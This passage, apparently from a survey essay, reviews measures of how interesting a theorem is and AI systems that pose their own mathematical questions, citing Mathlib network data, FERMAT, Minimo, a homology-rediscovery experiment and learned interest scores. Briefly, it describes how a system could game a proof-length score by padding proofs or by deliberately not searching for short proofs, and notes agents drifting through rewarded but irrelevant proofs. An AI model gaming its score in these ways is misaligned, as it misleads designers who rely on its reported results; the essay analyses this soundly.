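The busy beaver theorems have long proofs but are hardly used in other proofs. Several proposals are therefore based on a theorem's position in the network of results. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that an important statement may be a hub, from which unusually many deductions lead to other important statements, or a bottleneck, which connects parts of mathematics that would otherwise have little connection. They give the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of connecting different fields.

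A statement that is a hub in the network of known mathematics may not be special among all provable statements. Barkeshli and colleagues would like to know whether such hubs are special, but every statement in the full network can have infinitely many connections. To compare hubs there, they would have to give statements less weight the more complicated they are, so that the totals stay finite. The number of statements grows so fast with size that they are unsure whether this could work better than ignoring all statements beyond a certain size.

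The definition of a hub is also circular, because a hub is a statement that leads to other important statements. PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages, deals with this by scoring everything at once. A hypothetical reader wanders through a library of theorems, at each step either following a reference from the current theorem to one it uses or jumping to a theorem at random. A theorem's score is the share of time the reader spends there. If the library has only two theorems and a lemma that both cite, a reader who follows references half the time, and jumps whenever there is nothing to follow, spends half their time at the lemma and a quarter at each theorem.

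Aksenov and colleagues propose a version in which the random jumps favour entries with high values of T₀ and I₀. A theorem can then score well either because its own T₀ or I₀ is high or because high-scoring theorems rely on it. They leave open how often to jump and how to weigh T₀ against I₀, and warn that a poor choice could make the wanderer spend nearly all its time at the axioms.

Data from Mathlib suggest that references are a poor guide to importance unless someone filters them first. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) maps 8.4 million references between about 308,000 entries. The second most cited entry, with 69,580 citations, is the fact that everything equals itself. The Chinese Remainder Theorem, a classic result, is not in the top 100. Lean inserts about three quarters of the references automatically, and most of the top entries are part of Lean's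 infrastructure.

Li and colleagues compared citation counts with ordinary PageRank and with betweenness, which measures how often an entry lies on the shortest path between two others. These are the top three by each measure:

| | Citations | PageRank | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading a numeral such as 2 as a number | Constructing a category | The real numbers |
| 2 | a = a | Setting up numerals for a number system | Constructing a real number |
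| 3 | Treating an object as a function | A marker that helps Lean fill in details | The ordering of the fractions |

Only one entry, a = a, appears in more than one of the three top-ten lists, so anyone who wants a single network measure has to choose which kind of importance to count.

Citation counts measure the value of basic concepts better than that of theorems. Among newly defined types of object, the most cited include categories, the real numbers and topological spaces, which mathematicians would also recognise as central. Among theorems, the most cited are simple rules about equality. In Mathlib, 44.8% of theorems have no citations from elsewhere in the library. Some of these are copies that Lean makes automatically, such as a version for addition of a result about multiplication. A great theorem at the end of a long line of work can also have no citations, and would then score the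 same as one of these copies.

A bottleneck may exist only because of how people built the library. The fact that cosine has a zero between 1 and 2 ranks fifth by betweenness. Mathlib defines π as twice that zero, so everything that involves π depends on this fact. If Mathlib had defined π by the area of a circle, the fact would probably have ranked much lower, although trigonometry would be the same.

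### Which formulas a program can compute

| Formula | What a program has to examine | Can it compute the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Statements within k steps | Everything provable in k steps | In principle, but there are far too many |
| Efficiency with the shortest proof | All possible proofs | Not for every statement |
| Kolmogorov complexity | All possible programs | No |
| Abstraction utility | One definition and one collection of proofs | Yes |
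| T₀ and I₀ | One library | Yes |
| Citations, PageRank and betweenness | One library | Yes, though betweenness may need sampling |

The practical formulas all depend on a particular collection of proofs, so reorganising the collection can change the scores even though the same theorems are true. The formulas that avoid this consider all possible proofs or programs, so nobody can use them directly.

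The choice between the two kinds also affects how an AI system could raise its score. A system that maximises I₀ could pad its proofs with unnecessary steps. Padding would not raise a statement's efficiency, which depends on the length of its shortest proof, but the designer would have to estimate that length. If the estimate came from the system's own search, the system could raise its score by not looking for short proofs.

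### Does compression explain what people prefer?

People might value compression because their memories are limited. Bengio and Whitammer point out that we can keep only a handful of items in mind at once, and suggest that this may force us to form abstractions. On this view, mathematicians like the concept of a group because it lets them think about many different things as one.

But the same limits also affect which theorems people can find. In a simple model by Barkeshli and colleagues, the time needed to find a proof grows exponentially with its length, so proofs above a certain length are practically out of reach until somebody invents definitions that shorten them. If that is right, people have only ever been able to choose from the compressible part of mathematics, so the compressibility of what they chose doesn't show that they chose it for that reason.

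Telling these explanations apart would require comparing theorems that people value with others that compress equally well but that nobody cares about. The chain of statements built from 2 + 2 = 4 already shows that compressibility alone does not make a statement valuable. People can also care about a question without it having a compressible answer. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Aksenov and colleagues write that if it is true but has no proof, they would not count it as part of human mathematics, even though people are interested in it. Mathematicians worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years without a proof whose length they could measure.

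A defender of compression could reply that mathematicians were responding to an estimate of future compression. They may have expected any proof of the Riemann hypothesis to be long, or to require concepts that would shorten many other proofs. This is plausible, since Gowers valued his problem about Ramsey numbers for the major new technique he expected a solution to need. But none of the formulas above calculates such an estimate.

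Some of the compression in Mathlib may also come from editing. Its contributors try to turn repeated arguments into lemmas that others can use, and they achieved more of the possible compression than people writing research code did. The gap may reflect differences in subject matter, but we would also expect it if people often find a result interesting first and tidy up its proof later.

Experiments outside mathematics partly support compression. According to *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026), earlier researchers found that a program that learned abstractions by compression explained only some of the abstractions people reused. To match people's behaviour, they had to add other preferences, such as economy of movement. The 2026 paper studies people who have to form abstractions before they know their future tasks. This setup matches the position of a mathematician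 proposing a definition better than the abstraction utility formula does, because the formula counts only savings in existing proofs.

Aksenov and colleagues acknowledged in March 2026 that nobody had systematically compared their measures for theorems with people's judgements of how interesting a theorem is. Gangloff has since tested several similar measures against the results that mathematicians single out.

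## AI systems that choose their own questions

The formulas for interest score a theorem or definition that somebody already has. A system that chooses its own questions also has to decide what to try next, before it knows what it will find. Barkeshli and colleagues describe a loop that several such systems share:

1. Choose a goal, such as a conjecture to prove.
2. Attempt it, with a limit on the time.
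3. Learn from the attempt, for example by training on a successful proof or by turning a recurring pattern into a definition.
4. Decide which new conjectures, proofs and definitions to keep, then start again.

A system that can multiply might define "a divides b" to mean that some whole number times a gives b, and then conjecture that if a divides b and b divides c, then a divides c. It could then prove this, train on the proof and keep the definition for the next round. But it could just as well have defined a relation that holds when 17 times a gives b, and proved facts about that. A proof checker would reward correct proofs in either case, so something else has to steer the system towards divisibility.

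| System | Where its questions come from | What steers it |
|---|---|---|
| AM and HR | Rules for building new concepts from old ones | Hand-written rules about interest |
| Graffiti | Inequalities between properties of networks | Hand-written tests for good conjectures |
| Minimo | A language model trained on its own results | A reward for conjectures it can only just prove |
| FERMAT with EvoAbstract | Thirteen rules for making definitions and conjectures | A reward for reaching concepts on a list |
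| Aggarwal and colleagues' system | Formulas fitted to data about surfaces | A reward for proving a conjecture while an opponent tries to prevent it |

### Rules written by hand

AM (1977), an early program that explored elementary set theory and number theory, had 243 hand-picked rules of thumb, according to *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025). A later program, HR (2000), used a few rules for making concepts and some short formulas for choosing which concepts to develop. One formula, applicability, is the share of known examples that satisfy the concept. Another, comprehensibility, is 1 divided by the number of steps needed to build the concept. If HR had looked at the numbers from 1 to 10 and built "even" in two steps, both scores would be 1/2.

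The 1980s program Graffiti made conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. It looked for inequalities that held for every graph in its database, then used hand-written rules to pick out the simple ones that seemed likely to hold in general. One of its conjectures was that in a connected graph, the average distance between two points is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. Fan Chung proved this in 1988.

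Graffiti's conjectures led to many published papers, so a hand-written rule can pick out questions that mathematicians want to answer. But its users chose which properties of graphs it could compare, and it could not prove its conjectures. Barkeshli and colleagues note that a sceptic can still credit all such discoveries to people using a computer as a tool.

### Minimo and the edge of ability

Minimo (2024) replaces rules about what is interesting with a measure of difficulty. It starts from the axioms of a subject such as arithmetic, and its language model is trained on no mathematics except its own output. The model proposes conjectures, and a search program looks for proofs, giving each step a probability. For example, a three-step proof whose steps have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has an overall probability of 0.02, so the conjecture is hard but within reach. Minimo trains the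 model to propose more conjectures near the limit of what it can prove. An unsuccessful search often proves some intermediate statements, and Minimo also learns from these by treating each as if it had been the goal.

This reward does not depend on a list of human concepts, and it never runs out, because the limit of what the prover can prove moves as it improves. But a conjecture can have the right difficulty without being interesting. For example, ever longer sums of large numbers could supply conjectures just within the prover's reach forever. Minimo also cannot invent definitions beyond those it started with, so it could not have arrived at groups or homology. Minimo is good evidence that a designer can write down a reward that keeps a prover learning, but the first claim is about good mathematics, and a system could keep learning without producing any.

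Barkeshli and colleagues suggest tying the reward to a broad class of natural problems instead. A system could receive a stream of random equations and have to find their whole-number solutions or argue that doing so is intrinsically hard. The system would need good definitions to keep improving, even though it would earn no direct reward for them. Someone would still have to decide how often each kind of equation appears, and the ideas that help with random equations may not be those number theorists value.

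### FERMAT and EvoAbstract

In November 2025, Tsoukalas and colleagues introduced FERMAT, an environment in which a program can build a mathematical theory, and EvoAbstract, a method for learning which concepts are worth developing. FERMAT has nine rules for making definitions. One of them turns "x times z equals y" into "there is some z for which x times z equals y", which means that x divides y. Another fixes x at 2, which gives "y is even". Four more rules turn concepts into conjectures, for example that one concept implies another. Z3, an existing prover, then has two seconds to settle each conjecture.

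The program gets an extrinsic reward of 1 whenever it creates something on a list of targets, and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose 180 definitions, theorems and conjectures as targets for number theory, mostly from a textbook used to train Olympiad contestants, and another 67 targets about a finite field, a number system with 27 elements. Since the program rarely hits a target, it also needs an intrinsic reward to guide it from step to step. The intrinsic reward is a short piece of code that scores how interesting each concept is, given everything the program has found so far.

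EvoAbstract searches for scoring code that leads to as many targets as possible. It works like FunSearch, with runs of FERMAT supplying the scores, but it has an extra step. Every eight rounds, a language model picks out useful pieces of the successful code and stores them as named functions that later versions can reuse. The table gives the average number of targets found in a 60-second run:

| Scoring method | Starting from 0, "add one" and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
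|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Five HR measures, equally weighted | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Best of 64 attempts by GPT-4o | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Searching for scoring code clearly works better than using HR's rules, at least when the program starts from basic arithmetic. The evidence for EvoAbstract's extra step, storing functions for reuse, is weaker. EvoAbstract beat FunSearch from only one of the three starting points, by 1.6 targets, and its standard deviation there was 10.5. Tsoukalas and colleagues think that reusing stored functions helped early on but later made the new code too similar to the old. They used GPT-4o mini for the search, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so a repeat with a newer model might give different results.

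Of HR's rules, the one that favours concepts built in few steps did best. HR's novelty score did about as well as chance, but this may be weak evidence about novelty, because the formula as printed gives a higher score to a concept that shares its examples with more other concepts.

Starting from 0, "add one" and equality, the program reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors of a number. Starting from arithmetic, it reached powers and primes. It found few of the target conjectures. In the finite field, it found the operation of adding three copies of an element together, but not the fact that the result is always 0. Even the best scoring code rated equality too highly, which filled the theory with redundant statements. By the time the program discovered primes, it had so many other concepts that it rarely did anything useful with primes.

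FERMAT's real objective function is the list of targets, which people wrote. A concept better than anything in the textbook would receive no reward unless it was on the list. Some ideas appear on the list in more than one form. "Even", for example, can mean "divisible by 2" or "twice some number", so 24 targets may represent fewer than 24 ideas. Tsoukalas and colleagues included these duplicates partly to make the reward less sparse.

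This makes FERMAT weak evidence against the first claim. A program has raised its score on an explicit function, but the function measures rediscovery. A stronger test would check whether scoring code evolved on number theory picks out good concepts in a different field. EvoAbstract instead evolved separate code for each starting point, and the researchers scored that code on the same targets that had guided the search.

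### Rediscovering homology

Aggarwal and colleagues left any reference to holes out of their system's rewards to see whether it could arrive at homology, the theory that made "hole" precise.

Their data describe surfaces made of triangles. For each surface, one matrix records which vertices lie at the ends of each edge, and another records which edges border each triangle. The system receives the dimensions of these matrices and two standard quantities from linear algebra, the rank and the nullity. The nullity of the first matrix, n, is the number of independent loops of edges. The rank of the second, r, is the number of independent loops that bound a patch of triangles. The difference, n − r, is b₁, the Betti number for loops. It is 0 for a tetrahedron and 2 for a torus, the surface of a ring:

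| Surface | V | E | F | n | r | b₁ | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Torus with 14 triangles | 7 | 21 | 14 | 15 | 13 | 2 | 0 |

The system has two agents. The conjecturing agent controls a program that fits formulas to the data, joining the given quantities with plus, minus, times, "equals", "and", "implies" and "not". The sceptical agent sets the weight of each surface, so it can present counterexamples to a conjecture. It can also hide part of the data, much as Euler at first considered only solids without holes. An episode ends after 50 steps, or earlier if a prover working in Lean proves a conjecture that passes simple checks against triviality. The conjecturing agent gets its largest reward for a proof, and the sceptical agent loses the same amount. The conjecturing agent also gets a small reward for longer statements.

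In the simplest experiment, the surfaces were spheres and tori. The system proved that if n + 1 = F, then V − E + F is not 0. For the tetrahedron, 3 + 1 = 4 and V − E + F is 2. The statement does not apply to the torus, because 15 + 1 is not 14. The prover already had the facts that each surface is in one piece and encloses one region, which give n = E − V + 1 and r = F − 1. The condition n + 1 = F is therefore equivalent to n = r, or b₁ = 0. Subtracting the two equations gives b₁ = 2 − (V − E + F), so V − E + F must be exactly 2 when b₁ is 0. The system had connected the right two concepts but proved a weaker statement than it could have.

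To see which parts of the system mattered, Aggarwal and colleagues removed them one at a time, a method called ablation. They counted how often each version's statements contained V − E + F or b₁:

| Version | Contains V − E + F | Contains b₁ | Proven statements that contain either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.47% | 5.67% | 12.72% |
| Random noise added to the proof score | 1.15% | 1.99% | 7.84% |
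| No reward for proofs | 2.44% | 3.24% | 7.02% |
| No sceptical agent | 2.39% | 4.63% | 5.90% |
| Formula fitting alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

b₁ appeared in about 23 of the full system's 410 statements. Rewarding proofs seems to have raised this rate, because the 95% confidence interval is 4.5% to 7.2% with the reward and 2.3% to 4.3% without it. The reward hardly changed how often V − E + F appeared. This contrast fits Lakatos's view that mathematicians found homology by asking what a proof needed, whereas Euler could spot his formula in a table of examples. The sceptical agent's effect on b₁ is less certain, because the intervals with and without the agent overlap. The intervals reflect variation between 15 test episodes, not between separately trained systems.

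The reward favoured whatever this particular prover could prove, as two other statements show. One proven statement assumes both that b₁ = 0 and that b₁ = 2. No surface satisfies both conditions, so the statement is vacuously true. In an experiment that also included collections of separate spheres and tori, the system conjectured that the number of pieces equals the number of enclosed regions. This is true of every surface in that experiment and is a case of Poincaré duality, an important theorem in topology. But it does not follow from linear algebra alone, so the prover could not prove it, and Aggarwal and colleagues list it among the system's failures.

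### Did the target supply the objective?

Nobody rewarded the system for finding b₁, so homology was not its objective in the way that the list of targets was FERMAT's. But people had defined much of the problem before the system started. They gave it the ranks and nullities, along with the number of edges, which Descartes had apparently not thought worth counting. The data contain seven different quantities, and subtracting one of the 21 possible pairs gives b₁. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that describing surfaces with this kind of algebra was itself a breakthrough that is hard to control for.

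They also chose the surfaces. If they had used only spheres, b₁ would always have been 0 and the system would have been unlikely to identify it. When they added Klein bottles, which are closed surfaces with no separate inside and outside, the system identified Betti numbers much more often.

The ablations address part of this objection, because every version had the same inputs. Formula fitting alone produced 750 statements, none of which used b₁, so finding the right subtraction was harder than it looks. The difference must come from the rewards and the interaction between the agents.

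But the system never singled out b₁ as a discovery. About 94% of its statements did not contain b₁, and people found the rest by searching for an expression they already knew was important. They relied on their own knowledge of topology for the last step of the loop, deciding what to keep. Someone exploring a new field would have 410 statements and no way of telling which 23 mattered. It would help to know how often other expressions of the same length, such as n − V, appeared. If they were just as common, the 5.67% figure would not show that b₁ was more useful to the system than they were.

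Michael Harris proposed a challenge: give a geometry program Euclid's axioms, let it make its own constructions and see whether it rediscovers V − E + F. Aggarwal and colleagues believe they have essentially met this challenge, but their result is more limited because their system started from surfaces that people had already built and summarised in numbers.

They conclude that interest may not need to be part of the objective, because it can emerge when agents pursue simpler goals. The experiment makes this more plausible but does not refute the first claim. That would require similar rewards to lead to a concept that nobody had in mind when choosing the data and that mathematicians find valuable. Aggarwal and Kim are now working on an experiment with three-dimensional spaces, where this might be possible.

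### Language models and the same surfaces

Aggarwal and colleagues also gave five general language models the data on spheres and tori, as rows of eight unlabelled numbers. They asked for a formula that was mathematically interesting and true of much of the data. They counted a response as a success if it identified the numbers as descriptions of surfaces and connected them with homology. Six prompts included mild hints, such as suggesting linear maps, and a seventh recommended thinking about "invariants of shape".

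| Model | Six prompts with mild hints | Prompt that mentions shape |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0 of 60 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 60 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 60 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 of 60 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 12 of 60 | 10 of 10 |

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were among the best public models when the paper appeared at the end of November 2026. Opus 4.8 dates from May 2026, and the other two are older. Homology appeared many times in the training data of all five models, so they only had to recognise it. Letting them run their own code did not help.

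The models did find patterns. Opus 4.8 found that 2E = 3F, which holds because every triangle has three edges and every edge belongs to two triangles. It also found that the rows fall into two types, which are in fact the spheres and the tori. But it connected the numbers with a topic in the theory of fractions. Astra typically described the rows as points on two parallel lines, which was correct for every row but had nothing to do with surfaces.

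The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the models faced a different test from the small system. The small system passed if its formula contained the right expression, even without an explanation. In one response, Astra picked out V − E + F, observed that it was always 0 or 2 and mentioned the Euler characteristic, the usual name for this total. Aggarwal and colleagues judged this unsatisfactory because Astra did not interpret the rest of the algebra, but similar content from the small system would probably have counted as noticing V − E + F. The prompts also asked for an interesting formula, and one that described every row exactly could reasonably qualify.

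Fable 5.2's successes are also hard to interpret. Models trained after the first version of the paper came out could mostly describe it when asked, so Fable may have recalled the experiment from its training. The test does show that a model can be very good at proofs and still miss a connection that Aggarwal and colleagues think would be fairly routine for a mathematician who knows basic topology.

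### Correct proofs that lead away from the problem

Language models also choose questions when they work on long proofs, because people set the final theorem but the models decide which intermediate statements to prove. In November 2026, *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (Huang, Wang and colleagues) studied these choices using teams of agents built on models such as GPT and DeepSeek. The most persistent failure in the study was a sequence of correct proofs "that led away from the problem".

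The pattern that Huang and colleagues call reasoning-chain overfitting typically began when an agent could not prove a step. The agent would add a condition that made the step work, then spend the next round trying to prove that condition. Every new proof passed the checks, so an agent rewarded for each verified result would have had no reason to stop.

One of their examples is a conjecture that Harold Grad made in 1970 about plasma held by a magnetic field inside a ring-shaped vessel. Grad conjectured that the volumes the plasma can have, marked on a number line, cover a positive total length. An existing system, Danus, tried to show that the volumes fill a whole interval. It proved that they do if a continuous family of suitable surfaces exists, but it did not find such a family. Huang and colleagues' agents used the fact that the conjecture allows gaps. They left out the awkward cases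 and showed that the remaining volumes still cover a positive length, at least in vessels close to a perfectly symmetrical ring.

Their agents work in parallel. One reasons forwards from known results, another works backwards from the theorem to find what would be enough to prove it, and a third looks for counterexamples to the intermediate statements. A coordinating agent uses their reports to set the next goal. In a problem about the effort needed to spread sand evenly over a square, the agents were trying to adjust a large family of functions near the square's edges. A counterexample showed that no single adjustment would work for all of them. Working backwards then showed that the proof needed only one number, an average over the whole family, so the agents could switch to easier functions with the same average.

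Huang and colleagues do not say how often the failure occurs. They also ran Danus under different conditions, so the comparison cannot show how much the three ways of working contributed. They propose a fairer test in which different systems start from the same stalled proof with the same model and budget. Researchers would then check whether the new goals eventually help prove the theorem.

The study extends the problem raised by the first claim to cases where the statement to be proved is fixed. Proving the final theorem is then the objective, but the reward is sparse. To choose a good intermediate question, a system needs to estimate which statements will help, and Huang and colleagues point out that this is often clear only once the proof is complete. Rewarding every verified step instead is easy, but it encourages the behaviour they observed.

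They also used the agents to look for new questions around ten of Erdős's problems, nine of which had already been solved. One problem concerns a walk in which a coin toss decides whether to follow each of n arrows forwards or backwards. The agents found a new proof that such walks end near their starting point often enough. They then asked whether, for biased coins, the probabilities of the different walks can be changed so that every walk ends within a fixed distance of the average endpoint, while each coin keeps its bias and the tosses stay close enough to independent. The agents found that a distance of 2 is too small, but that any larger distance works when the arrows all point the same way. They conjectured that some fixed distance works for arrows in any directions. The models can therefore pose precise new questions, but people had picked the ten problems, and the study includes no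 independent judgement of whether mathematicians want the answer.

### General models on research tasks

The research group Epoch AI has tested how well general models do the work of its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The tasks also included planning research projects. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

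*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and fail to recognise which findings were important.

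A general model would refute the first claim if it produced concepts that mathematicians adopt. To do that, it would have to choose worthwhile directions and recognise important results, and Hong found current models weak at both. The evidence is indirect, because Epoch's work is not mathematics. It may also soon be out of date, because Fable's average rose by 17 points between the two rounds, though the rounds may not be comparable.

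Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. If a system runs the discovery loop without supervision, and the same model makes the discoveries and decides which ones to keep, it may discard a good idea in favour of a worse one of its own.

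## Learning what is interesting from mathematicians' choices

A designer who cannot write a formula for how interesting a result is can try to infer one from the results that mathematicians single out, much as a spam filter learns from messages that users marked as spam. Gangloff applied this approach to theorems in November 2026.

### Three kinds of choice in Mathlib

Mathlib's contributors leave three kinds of record of which theorems they consider important:

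- Marked theorems appear among the "main results" that contributors list at the top of a file. There are 3,205 of them.
- Listed theorems appear on at least one of four lists, which include a list of 100 famous theorems and the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
- Named theorems have a name in their documentation, such as "Fermat's little theorem". There are 1,684 of them.

Gangloff compared these with the rest of Mathlib's roughly 237,000 hand-written theorems. Only about one theorem in 74 is marked, and the three groups hardly overlap.

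Singling out a result is an imperfect sign that it is interesting. A theorem by a famous author is more likely to get a name, a curriculum may include a result because it is easy to teach, and people may overlook a good result in the middle of a long proof. Gangloff argues that these distortions affect different groups, so a pattern that appears in all three groups is unlikely to come from any one distortion.

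### A weighted score

Gangloff's program measured 15 features of each theorem that are known as soon as somebody has proved it. They include the length of the statement, the ratio of the proof's length to the statement's (much like I₀), the length of the longest chain of earlier results that the theorem depends on, and how evenly the proof draws on different subfields. Another is surprisal, or how improbable the wording is according to a language model. The program converted each measurement to a percentile within the theorem's subfield, so it compared algebra theorems, for example, only with other algebra theorems.

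The score is a weighted sum of these percentiles. Suppose there were only two features, chain length with a weight of 0.6 and proof ratio with a weight of 0.4. A theorem at the 90th percentile for chain length and the 50th for proof ratio would score 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74. One at the 60th and 80th percentiles would score 68 and rank lower. Gangloff chose the features but used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that best separated the selected theorems from the others.

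Gangloff tested each score by its AUROC, which is the chance that the score ranks a random selected theorem above a random unselected one from the same subfield. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Gangloff always tested the weights on files that were not used to fit them.

| Score | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
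| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Use in later proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features known at the time of proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge, shown only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge combined | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The single measures help predict what people choose, but a combination predicts it better. Adding later use to the features changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. An exploring system could therefore score a theorem immediately after proving it, before anyone has used it.

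An AUROC of 0.783 is of limited use because marked theorems are so rare. In a subfield with 10,000 unmarked theorems, about 2,200 of them would rank above an average marked theorem. The score can help a system discard most of its uninteresting results, but it can't pick out the few that matter. The task is also harder when the alternatives are similar. When Gangloff compared selected theorems with ordinary lemmas from the same file, mostly of about the same size, the features ranked the selected theorem higher only about 60% of the time.

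The judge in the table is Qwen2.5-32B, a language model that rated each theorem from 0 for a routine lemma to 9 for a famous landmark. Gangloff hid the theorems' names and did not train the model on the three groups. When Gangloff also gave it the proofs, it did about as well as the features on marked and named theorems and better on listed ones. Gangloff attributes its lead on listed theorems to knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and write surveys about. Qwen2.5 and the second judge, Llama 3.1, both date from 2024, so a current model would probably do better.

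### One set of weights for several groups

The second claim would gain support if each group of mathematicians needed its own weights. Gangloff fitted one shared set of weights to all three groups and compared it with weights tailored to each. On marked theorems, the shared weights had an AUROC of 0.758 and the tailored ones 0.783. Guessing gives 0.5, so the shared weights kept 91% (0.258/0.283) of the tailored weights' advantage over guessing. They kept 99% on listed theorems and 98% on named ones.

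These percentages are high partly because the shared weights had learned from all three groups. A stricter test is to learn weights from one group and use them to rank another. Weights learned from named theorems had an AUROC of 0.706 on marked ones, keeping only 73% of the signal above chance. Weights learned from the lists did much better on named theorems, keeping about 94%. The people who write a file's introduction therefore seem to choose somewhat differently from those who compile lists or name theorems.

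The shared weights favour theorems whose proofs are long compared with their statements and rest on deep chains of results from several subfields. This resembles the theory-builder's idea of depth that Gowers described. Weights fitted to a single subfield did no better than the shared ones, although combinatorialists, whom Gowers counted among the problem-solvers, might be expected to need different weights. This is weak evidence that mathematicians in all subfields have the same taste, because each subfield has fewer examples to learn from and none of the features measures whether a proof contains an idea that people can reuse elsewhere, which Gowers' problem-solvers prize.

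Individual mathematicians differ in taste. Gangloff examined which results about 500 mathematicians with many papers stated in their introductions. The program made two estimates of how each author's weights differed from the average, one from each half of the author's papers. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same field. These differences in taste are therefore stable, but they had little effect on the rankings.

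Gangloff also applied Mathlib's weights to the libraries of two other proof assistants, Metamath and HOL Light, using the five features that all three share. On Metamath's share of the 100 famous theorems, Mathlib's weights had an AUROC of 0.769, close to the 0.778 for weights fitted to Metamath itself. Because Gangloff used the same list of 100 theorems for Mathlib, this test shows that the features carry over to another formal language, but it is much weaker evidence that a different community would choose the same theorems. On Metamath's results that have a name but not a person's name, the weights did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.416. Most of these are elementary laws such as the commutative law, which people presumably named because they use them constantly.

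### Predicting later choices

A score that only reproduces existing reputations would be of little use to a system that produces new results. Gangloff therefore fitted the weights to Mathlib's lists as they stood on four past dates, then tested whether the score predicted which theorems people added later. The AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.85, and the judge did slightly better. But the additions included classics such as Roth's theorem, from the 1950s, which mathematicians had admired for decades before anyone put it into Lean. The test therefore mostly measures how well the score predicts which already known theorems the lists' editors will add.

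Citations are a better test, because later authors decide which results to cite. In 4,244 papers, Gangloff tried to predict which numbered results other papers would cite. The features and judge together had an AUROC of 0.601. The original authors' choices of what to put in the introduction and whether to call a result a theorem or a lemma did better, at 0.625. Adding the features and judge to these choices raised the AUROC by 0.025.

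On papers newer than the model, the judge was slightly better at picking out the results that authors put in their introductions, so it was not simply remembering the papers.

All of these tests cover periods in which the main concepts stayed the same, so they can't show whether today's weights would still hold after a change like the one that made mathematicians lose interest in ring-shaped faces. The second claim is most plausible for changes of that kind.

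### Definitions and close variants

The score works poorly for definitions, which matter most for defining problems. Mathlib's files also list their main definitions, and the features identified these with an AUROC of only 0.609. The judge scored 0.549, and weights learned from theorems scored 0.522, barely better than guessing. A definition's use in later results was the best predictor, at 0.677. Gangloff also tried to predict which definitions people would use most after July 2024, but the features added nothing to predictions based on how much people already used each definition. As with groups in 1824, people could not tell a definition's value from its form.

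A system that poses its own questions also has to choose between versions of a statement. Gangloff had a language model write special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial rewordings of 1,467 selected theorems, and kept the versions a prover could prove. With the trivial rewordings removed, ranking by the features put the real theorem first in 62% of cases, compared with 45% for the judge and 26% for guessing.

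But most of this success came from the surprisal of each statement given the text before it in the file. The author had written that text to lead up to the real theorem, so it revealed the answer. A system exploring new mathematics would have no such text. Without the preceding text, and with the trivial rewordings included again, the features succeeded in 33% of cases, compared with 21% for guessing. Even this small advantage seems to come from quirks in how the language model wrote its variants.

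### People and models rating problems

Researchers can also ask people directly what they find interesting, instead of inferring it from records. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people recruited online, all with some college mathematics, to rate school contest problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. Each person rated 10 of the 18 problems, and 12 language models rated the same problems about 20 times each.

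The models' average ratings agreed fairly well with people's. The squared correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 across models. When the researchers split the people randomly into two halves, the squared correlation between the halves was 0.72, so the best models matched people about as well as people matched each other. There were only 18 problems, and one was "What is 28 + 13?", so some of this agreement may come from recognising the obviously dull ones.

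The models did much worse at reproducing the variety of human opinion. One measure of this is how many points the ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one set into the other. The distance was 9.5 points between two halves of the people, but about 21 between people and GPT-5. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, came closest at 12.4, but that may be an accident, because its distance rose to 19.0 when the researchers made its answers less random. Pooling four different models brought the distance down to about 9.

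Models also tended to rate harder problems as more interesting. The squared correlation between interest and difficulty was 0.47 for an average person and 0.96 for OpenAI's o3. Part of the gap may be noise, since each person rated a problem only once. But if a model's interest ratings mostly reflect difficulty, using them as a reward would bring back Minimo's weakness, which was that its conjectures could be suitably hard without being interesting.

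The researchers also surveyed 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad about what makes a problem interesting. For each possible reason, the contestants' answers ranged from "not important" to "very important", while most models gave only one or two different answers in 50 attempts. When rating particular problems, contestants most often praised a simple, elegant statement, an elegant solution, and a solution that needed no sophisticated theorems. Mathlib's marked theorems, by contrast, tend to rest on long chains of earlier results. A score learned from contest problems could therefore be a poor guide to research.

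GPT-5, among the newest models in the study, was more than a year old by December 2026. Repeating the study with current models could well give different results.

### Judging and posing

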